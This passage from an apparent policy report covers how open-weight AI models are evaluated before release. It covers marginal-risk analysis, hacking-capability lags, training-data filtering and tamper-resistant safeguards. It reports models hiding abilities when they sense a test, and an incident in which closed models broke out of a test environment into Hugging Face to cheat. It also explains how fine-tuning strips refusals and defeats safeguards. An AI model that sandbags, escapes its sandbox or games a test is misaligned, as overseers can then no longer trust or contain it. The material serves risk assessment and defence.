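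To test the worst case, Thinking Machines fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its weapons and hacking tests. It found that the variants offered no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The outside testers likewise found no ability that would meaningfully raise the risk beyond what such models already allow, and those that looked at safeguards did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

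Thinking Machines tested a wider range of harms than OpenAI's worst-case study did, but published less evidence about the worst case. It gave no scores for the non-refusing variants and did not describe the attacker's budget, so outsiders cannot tell how close the comparison was. The company describes training these variants only to comply, which reveals the abilities a model already has, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to become better at biology and hacking. It is also unclear whether FAR.AI worked with the non-refusing variants or only with the ordinary ones.

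Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) does report refusal scores for the ordinary version of Inkling, which scored 78% on the harmful requests in a test called FORTRESS, compared with 36% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and 96% for Anthropic's Fable 5. These scores are useful to a business choosing a model for its customers. Inkling still sometimes complies when a user presents a harmful request as role-play, so the card recommends running separate filters around the model.

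### Why a reassuring result can be wrong

Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can reveal a dangerous AI system but "cannot show that it is safe". When a model fails a dangerous task, the evaluator may simply not have tried hard enough. Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training dataset was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers have improved results by dividing a job among several cooperating agents. OpenAI had also removed some hazardous material from the original training data, and an attacker might make the model more capable by adding it back.

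An evaluator can reduce this problem by trying several methods and publishing how much each one helped. When OpenAI tested hacking ability, it tried other forms of training and let the model choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods raised the score by more than four percentage points. That makes a large hidden ability less likely, but the test covered only methods that existed in mid-2025.

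The weights of a published model stay the same while the tools around it improve. This matters for gpt-oss because many of its failures in hacking came from poor use of time and tools. Better software could manage time limits, track earlier attempts and send the model back to an approach it had abandoned. The developer can repeat the test later, but by then a worse result will mainly help it warn people and decide about the next release. A committee should therefore want a clear margin between the test result and the level it considers unacceptable, and a larger one if it expects the tools to improve quickly.

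Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, warn that such a model may conceal dangerous abilities during an evaluation. Removing refusals does not necessarily solve this, because a model can give a poor answer without refusing. Training the model to succeed at the task, as OpenAI did, probably gives more protection, because it rewards good answers. Thinking Machines asked Apollo Research to look for evaluation awareness in Inkling, but gives only a combined summary of the results from Apollo and the other outside testers.

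The developer usually has a strong interest in the result, because it has already paid for the training and may have promised customers a release date. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI relied on its own internal framework, judged gpt-oss against a changing standard and had no external oversight. METR and others did review the method, and OpenAI changed it in response, but they acted only as advisers. OpenAI still chose the tests, interpreted the scores and made the release decision. Thinking Machines gave its outside testers the model itself, which is a stronger check, but the public has only the company's short account of what they found. A regulator could ask for the testers' own reports, including any tests they wanted to run but could not.

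Even a well-resourced developer with good reason to test carefully may remain unsure whether its model is dangerous. According to Zhang, in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out, despite extensive tests, that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Because it hosted the model, Anthropic could continue to monitor its use after launch.

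### What other developers publish

Most developers of open models have published much less about their testing than OpenAI or Thinking Machines. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" that takes these risks into account. Of the 37 families of open-weight models they reviewed, all released between January 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four of their criteria (PE1 to PE4), and most met none. The researchers set these criteria themselves, and developers may have run tests without publishing them. Even so, careful worst-case testing is not yet normal. Özcan and colleagues similarly observe that in the weeks after gpt-oss came out, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models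 of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a good example because several outside groups tested it after its release on 16 June 2026. One was CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) records that Z.ai had reported no results on safeguards, hacking ability or how well the model resists hijacking.

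CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. The model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved writing code to exploit real software flaws without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used only prompts and did not test a version with its refusals removed.

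SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found even weaker safeguards in GLM-5.2. The model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking and biology tasks. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer TechCrunch's questions.

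SaferAI's finding seems to conflict with Thinking Machines' comparison, in which GLM-5.2 scored 98.5% on StrongREJECT, another test of refusals. The most likely explanation is that the tasks are worded differently. Many tests of refusals use obviously harmful requests, whereas a hacking exercise can look like ordinary security work. CAISI's two sets of cyber tests differ in the same way. A release committee that sees a single refusal rate should therefore ask to read some of the test questions.

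The comparison with Opus 4.7 also needs careful reading. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", meaning that safeguards matter as well as ability. That is plainly right for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it holds mainly for casual users, who use it as published, because a determined attacker can get a version without refusals. Stronger refusals in GLM-5.2 would have made careless misuse harder but would have changed the worst case very little. Their absence also made evaluation easier, because evaluators don't have to modify a model that never refuses hacking tasks to measure its present ability. GLM-5.2's 21.4% on the full set of exploit-writing tasks, against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, is therefore probably a fair measure of what it could do as published. How much further training would add is unknown.

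Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives more detail on that ability. Irregular ran the weights on its own hardware and found that the model had strong technical skills in several kinds of attack. It also solved three tasks that required it to combine several steps and adapt when its first approach failed. Such findings can help defenders, but they came too late to influence the release.

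Z.ai did more before publishing the next version, GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This time it published hacking scores and worked with vetted security partners during the delay, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Two weeks is a short time to find out what a model can do with better tools or more training. At the end of October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new finding that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

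## Estimating what a release adds to the risks and benefits that already exist

A worst-case test shows how dangerous people could make a model. A release committee also needs to know the release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already allow. If a model can explain how to grow a bacterium, but any microbiology textbook can too, publishing the model adds little risk. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both argued from marginal risk when they published gpt-oss and Inkling, respectively.

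### The six steps of a marginal-risk analysis

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a method, which they based on threat modelling in computer security. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
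3. Describe the defences that exist already, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk in spite of these defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In the fourth step, the analyst can compare publishing the weights with either a world without the model or an API-only release with the checks the host actually runs.

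Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples, which came out very differently.

| Step | Searching software for flaws | Sexual images of real people made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups who target acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Free tools already automate part of the search | Photoshop and face-swapping programs; one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 images |
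| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, the same search tools | Platforms can remove images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals |
| Added by open models | No known successful use by attackers | Fine-tuned models depict specific people, and non-experts can use them; there are documented victims |
| New defences | Good: defenders can scan their own code and watch their own systems | Poor against the models, which can run on a laptop; better against sites that spread specialised versions |
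| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing the models already published |

They judged the marginal risk low for the software flaws and considerable for the images. They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that open models have made society less safe.

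The left-hand column was a fair summary in February 2024 but is now out of date. GLM-5.3 can turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, so nobody could fill in the fourth row the same way today. A committee has to work through the six steps again for each release because the earlier answers can't be carried over. The assumption in the last row, that defenders have better tools than attackers, now needs measuring.

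Kapoor and colleagues also identify limits that no update would fix. The method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding it, and it covers only risks that somebody has thought of.

### Collect, evaluate, act

The US government addressed marginal risk in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had called for the report, and the public submitted 332 comments.

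NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must be greater with public weights than with closed ones. It must exceed the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, or from smaller models. And it must come from future releases and add to the risk from weights already in circulation, which no policy can recall. The same conditions apply to benefits.

The report recommends a cycle of three activities. The government should collect evidence through audits, research and a list of specific risks, each with indicators and thresholds. It should evaluate the evidence, including by measuring what NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the government should consider acting on the weights or elsewhere along the path to harm.

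An appendix illustrates this with a grid for a weapon that someone might build with a model's help. Officials would track how much education the builder needs and how hard the materials are to get. If a person with a specialised master's degree could build it with materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the recommended response is for the government to consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If the law already controls the materials tightly, the recommendation is to do nothing. NTIA offers the grid only as a template, but it shows that the same model can call for different responses depending on how well society guards the other steps.

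NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It recognized a problem with its advice, since most research covers models that have already been released, and proof of a serious danger might arrive only after the release that caused it.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but some of the monitoring NTIA had recommended has continued. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it was the best Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones. CAISI made a similar comparison for GLM-5.2 in 2026. These comparisons correspond to the "evaluate" part of the cycle.

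### How far open models trail in hacking

The most careful public measurement of the runway comes from Britain's AISI. In July 2026 it compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released before them. For each open model, it looked for a closed one with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. Of these tasks, 18 were suited to people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 to apprentices, 19 to practitioners and 8 to experts with more than ten years in the field. A model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

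The other kind was a simulated attack on a whole network. In the main example, "The Last Ones", a model starts with a foothold in a company network of about 20 machines and must complete a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed model on the narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
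| Result in the simulated network | As far as Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a full network run | About $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $1.19, against $85 |
| Average cost of a task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

AISI used GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, to estimate an overall lag of 4 to 7 months. In its unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The lag seems to have shortened, but the new figure depends on very few models, and one unusually good release can shift it.

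The costs matter as much as the lag. For the price of one network run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could pay for about 70 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro gets less far on each. (AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices and ran the open models elsewhere, so real costs may differ.)

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. The networks also have no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The difference matters because better software could make up for poor planning.

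AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It tested only hacking, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched dated from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI could not predict when, or whether, an open model would make the same jump.

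### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provides some evidence on that. The British and American institutes released it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published K3's weights.

In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the program in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 did so in none.

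K3 was therefore far behind the closed frontier, but its marginal risk depends more on how it compares with GLM-5.2, the best hacking model that anyone could already download. K3 was measurably better than GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. If one run in ten succeeds, ten independent runs would have about a 65% chance of at least one success, though this estimate is very rough because it is based on a single success.

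The institutes call the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited them to a few tests, and K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone. The institutes also tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. An ordinary customer of those models would get much less help with hacking than the scores suggest, so K3 may add more to what criminals can use than its distance from the frontier implies. The assessment does not give a score at which either government would have asked Moonshot to wait.

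The lag depends on how it is measured. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April. An open-weight model therefore did the same within about four months, but much less reliably. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a broader index of hacking tests. For general ability, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

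A committee should therefore not use a general ranking to estimate the lag for a dangerous ability. The Decoder offers one possible reason for the difference. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as US officials allege and China denies, Anthropic's filters would have kept most answers about hacking out of the training data. If this speculation is correct, a hosted model's safeguards also slow later open models in gaining dangerous abilities.

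### The lag as preparation time

AISI regards the lag as time that defenders can use. People with access to the best closed models can look for flaws and fix them before similar abilities become available without safeguards. For instance, the company that makes a hospital's booking software could scan its code with a closed model in February, write a fix in March and have the hospital install it before an equally capable open model appears in June.

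Experience so far suggests that the repairs take longest. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that Anthropic's AI scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects found 1,587 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic reported about 530 of them to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75 by 22 May 2026. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Some of the reports were probably recent, so the share of fixes will have risen since, but the figures show that a window of a few months can end before most of the known flaws are fixed. Users still have to install the fixes once they are available.

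Defenders also have more to prepare for in each successive window. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones. Newer models have since exceeded that trend. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. If the lag stays close to its recent length, an open model will probably have this ability in 2027.

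Astral Codex Ten's August 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* reaches a more relaxed conclusion. It argues that a lag of about six months gives society some warning, and that governments usually act after a first serious incident frightens people, so campaigners can wait for one before asking for a ban. It accepts that waiting could mean attacks costing billions of dollars. The political prediction is plausible, but a government that acts after the first big attack can only prevent later releases.

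### What people gain from open weights

NTIA's third condition, which concerns what a new release adds to those already published, is easy to forget when a developer lists the benefits of its model. But open weights in general have substantial benefits, and a committee that counted only risks would never approve a release.

Privacy is the most straightforward benefit. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can use it on patients' letters without sending them to anyone else. Some providers of hosted models let customers opt out of data collection, but Kapoor and colleagues note that outsiders can't always see what a provider does with the data. Banks and law firms have similar privacy needs. Running a model locally also helps people without a dependable internet connection.

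Researchers need the weights to study how a model produces its answers, or to test what happens when someone tampers with its safeguards. AISI says some of its transparency research depends on open models. Published weights also let others repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. For some questions, such as where a model's bias comes from, researchers also need the training data.

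Open weights make it cheaper to compete. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, and anyone building a product on them avoided that expense. But open weights don't increase the small number of companies that make the chips. Developers of open models also miss the user feedback that a hosted service collects, which may make it harder for them to keep up. In 2024 nobody had properly measured the economic gains, and Kapoor and colleagues asked competition authorities to do so.

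A less tangible benefit is that more people can decide how a model behaves. The provider of a hosted model alone decides which subjects it will discuss and in what tone. With the weights, a university can adapt a model to a language that no large company finds profitable to support. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also describe a political benefit, which is that countries without large AI companies gain some say over the technology. The framework is a joint work of the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai. Z.ai makes the GLM models and has an obvious interest in the matter, but AISI and NTIA list many of the same benefits.

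Kapoor and colleagues also expect open models to make AI more varied, so that one fault is less likely to affect everybody at once. Tse and colleagues, however, warn that thousands of applications built on a few published models inherit the same flaws. Both can be right, because people may give their versions very different styles while the underlying weaknesses stay the same.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

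Defence against hackers is the benefit that bears most directly on the risks above, and it had an unusually clear test in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an automated AI system carried out from start to finish. The system uploaded a malicious dataset, which ran code on one of the company's machines. It then collected passwords and keys and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models the public downloads.

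The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and wanted to use AI to analyze it. It first tried leading hosted models, but the analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so none of the attack data or credentials left its systems. Within hours it had a timeline, a list of the stolen credentials and a way to separate real damage from decoys, work that would normally have taken days.

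When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it did not know who was behind the attack. It turned out that OpenAI had caused it by accident. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing some of its models for hacking ability with their safeguards switched off. The models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. The attack therefore came from closed models, and an open model helped clean up after it.

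GLM-5.2 seldom refused hacking tasks that were not openly malicious, which had worried its evaluators but made it useful to the investigators here. A version that refused such tasks more firmly might have been no use to them.

This is still only one incident, and the company reporting it has a business built on open models. Hugging Face cautions against using the incident as an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it shared its experience with the providers. Those providers could solve part of the problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version, but access would have to be in place before an attack, and defenders would still have to send their logs to the provider. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before they need it.

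### When every release looks harmless beside the last

The main weakness of marginal risk is that the baseline changes as models are released. Once a model is public, it becomes part of the baseline against which the next developer compares its own model. A series of releases that each add a little risk can therefore produce a total increase that nobody would have accepted in a single release.

For example, suppose that 100 serious cyberattacks succeed each year before any open-weight model exists, and that each new model raises the number by 10%. Every release committee accepts an increase of up to 10% over the level at the time. The last column shows what would happen under a fixed ceiling of 150 attacks a year instead.

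| Release | Attacks a year (invented) | Increase over the previous level | Increase since the start | With a ceiling of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | | | |
| First | 110 | 10% | 10% | Allowed |
| Second | 121 | 10% | 21% | Allowed |
| Third | 133 | 10% | 33% | Allowed |
| Fourth | 146 | 10% | 46% | Allowed |
| Fifth | 161 | 10% | 61% | Refused |

After the eighth release there would be 214 attacks a year, more than twice as many as at the start, even though no committee would have broken its rule. In reality the increases would be uneven, and better defences could bring the number down. Real committees would also struggle to notice a 10% rise, because on a test with 41 tasks, a single task changes the score by more than two percentage points.

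Many people have noticed that risk can build up when each release is compared with earlier ones. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, calls this "risk creep" in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to approve an open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one. Even Tse and colleagues, a group that includes Z.ai, advise developers to review periodically whether the accumulated risk calls for a different threshold.

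One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes between comparing a model with the technology of a past year, such as 2023, and comparing it with the most dangerous models now available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and the paper recommends that they at least state which one it is. A committee can easily report both. In the invented series, the fifth developer would then have to write "10% more than today, 61% more than at the start".

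The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fixed limit can hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that vague limits on acceptable risk already discourage developers from publishing capable models whose properties are uncertain. If the fifth developer in the table ignores the ceiling, the level is 161 whatever anybody else does. A sixth developer with an equal model would still have to withhold it, even though this might prevent no attacks.

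### If an equal model is already public

The best defence of the moving baseline is that refusing one release achieves little if people can download an equally capable model today. Large companies use the same reasoning in their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published policies take competitors' models into account. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

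The argument is sound when the two models are equal, but that condition is hard to meet. According to Williams and colleagues, misuse would stay the same only if criminals also knew about the existing model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because two models with different strengths can do more together than either can alone. A second model can also increase accidental harm if it brings in new users. If both models give the same bad medical advice, for example, more people receive it.

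Williams and colleagues also doubt that a company can judge a competitor's model well enough to make the comparison. This objection is weaker for open weights, since anyone can download the other model and test it, as OpenAI did when assessing gpt-oss. But the comparison has to cover what an attacker would care about. Far more people can run a model that fits on a laptop than one with the same scores that needs a rack of chips, so the two are not equivalent. V4-Pro's low price would make it more useful to some attackers than a slightly better model at 70 times the price. A hosted model is also not equivalent to an open-weight model with the same abilities, as long as its provider can still refuse users.

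Most importantly, a developer that publishes the most capable open-weight model so far cannot argue that an equal model is already public. K3 was ahead of every other open-weight model in the institutes' hacking tests, so Moonshot could not have made this argument. It could have predicted that somebody else would soon publish an equal model, but even if that prediction was right, waiting has some value because it allows more time for repairs. NTIA adds that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute one more.

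A committee that measures a release's risks against a public model has to measure its benefits against the same model. If a company under attack can already analyse the intrusion with GLM-5.2 on its own servers, another model of the same ability, size and price adds almost nothing to its defences.

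## Reducing the risk before release: filtered data, tamper resistance and staged access

If a committee finds a model's marginal risk too high, the developer can change what the model knows, try to make its safeguards harder to remove, or widen access gradually while it can still revoke access, rather than withhold the weights permanently. Casper and colleagues sort the technical safeguards for open-weight models by stage, from choosing training data to monitoring after release. Filtering the training data is attractive because fine-tuning can't revive knowledge the model never had. An attacker would have to find that knowledge elsewhere and teach it to the model.

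### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers usually train a model on almost everything they can collect and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning removes the refusals so cheaply because the knowledge underneath is still there. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried removing the knowledge instead. They trained several language models from scratch that differed mainly in their training text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and read 550 billion tokens, most of it general web text, with more instructional and specialist material in a final phase. One model read everything. For the others, the researchers filtered out text related to biological threats, using up to two steps:

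1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on relevant topics. Documents with fewer than two such terms stayed in. That cleared about 92% of the documents.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which ones really concerned the unwanted subject and which were ordinary biology.

The classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The strictest version of the filter didn't use the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in the final one. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed about 5% of that phase's documents.

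The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. The public version is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

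The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, in about 10,000 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. So filtering also protects against safeguards being weakened by accident when a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents.

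Filtering stops working when somebody supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filter prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool may not need the model much. That is fair for a single fact, but the argument is weaker if a capable model can read forty papers and work out how they fit together. The study could not have shown whether one can, because its models had only 6.9 billion parameters.

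Running 10,000 steps is also not hard. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates its cost at around $200. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They expect the data to be the main obstacle, because the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and collecting truly hazardous material would take rarer expertise. If they are right, filtering stops amateurs and slows small groups but does little to stop a state. But an amateur could wait for somebody better funded to restore the knowledge and upload the model.

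Nobody knows yet how well the method works on large models. The study's models handled only text and had not been trained as chatbots. The forum post's writer knew of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with model size.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Thinking Machines hypothesizes that filtering training data can remove abilities that depend on particular facts a model can't easily work out by reasoning. Much of biology rests on experimental findings of this kind, such as which reagent works under which conditions, and a model trained without the documents that contain them would lack that knowledge. The company calls this an open research question, because a model that reasons well enough might reconstruct what the filter removed, and because the line between dangerous and ordinary science is blurry.

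Hacking depends much less on rare documents. To find a flaw in a hospital's booking software, a model has to read the code closely and work out what happens when the input is not what the programmer expected, which every good coding model learns to do. A developer could remove all the hacking manuals from the training data and still end up with a model that can hack, and removing the code would ruin the product. Filtering also can't withhold the most important information, the software itself, because the attacker supplies it in the prompt.

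Stricter filtering of the initial training text would probably not have prevented the jump in GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows the initial training on text. Hacking ability grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) also describes an identical 753-billion-parameter design with more post-training.

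Filtering also seems to do little to reduce a model's tendency to cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text cleaned of toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which don't depend on specific facts. A committee should therefore ask a developer which facts the filter removed, and not accept "we filtered harmful content" as an answer.

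### Training safeguards to survive fine-tuning

A developer whose model is already finished can't filter its training data without starting again. Researchers have tried to give such models tamper resistance, so that their safeguards survive deliberate modification. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR, which rehearses the attack during training. It starts with an ordinary safeguard that suppresses dangerous knowledge. In each later round, the training program simulates several attackers who fine-tune the model, measures what they would recover, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attacks recover less. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimise

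a · E[T(attack(θ))] + b · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, T is a penalty that is high when the attack succeeds, and E is the average over many attacks. R is a penalty for losing ordinary abilities. Without this penalty, the program could "protect" the model by filling it with noise. The numbers a and b set the balance between the two aims.

The choice of T mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors large, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. They then rewarded uncertainty instead, so that an attacked model would spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words. They tested the result against up to 26 attacks and reported resistance to hundreds of steps, whereas a handful of steps defeated ordinary refusals at the time.

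Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that claims of this kind were overstated. By then, the TAR researchers had extended their claim to 5,000 steps and 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues took a published TAR model and ran three of the original attacks five times each, using the original code and changing only the random order of the training examples. The TAR researchers had reported that two of the three failed completely. In the reruns, the best attempt with each raised the model's score on the biosecurity questions above 60%, close to its score before TAR, whereas guessing gives 25%. The best attempt matters because an attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result.

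They could also make the attack work reliably by raising the size of the adjustments more gradually, over 100 steps instead of 30, and then lowering it again. They suspect that TAR still worked largely by disrupting the attacker's first steps, the weakness its inventors had tried to remove. TAR also had serious side effects. The model gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%.

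Qi and colleagues compare a sound claim about a safeguard's durability to a safe's rating. A TL-15 certificate means the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it does not cover explosives. A developer can make a similar claim by stating the methods, computing budget and number of attempts that its safeguard survived.

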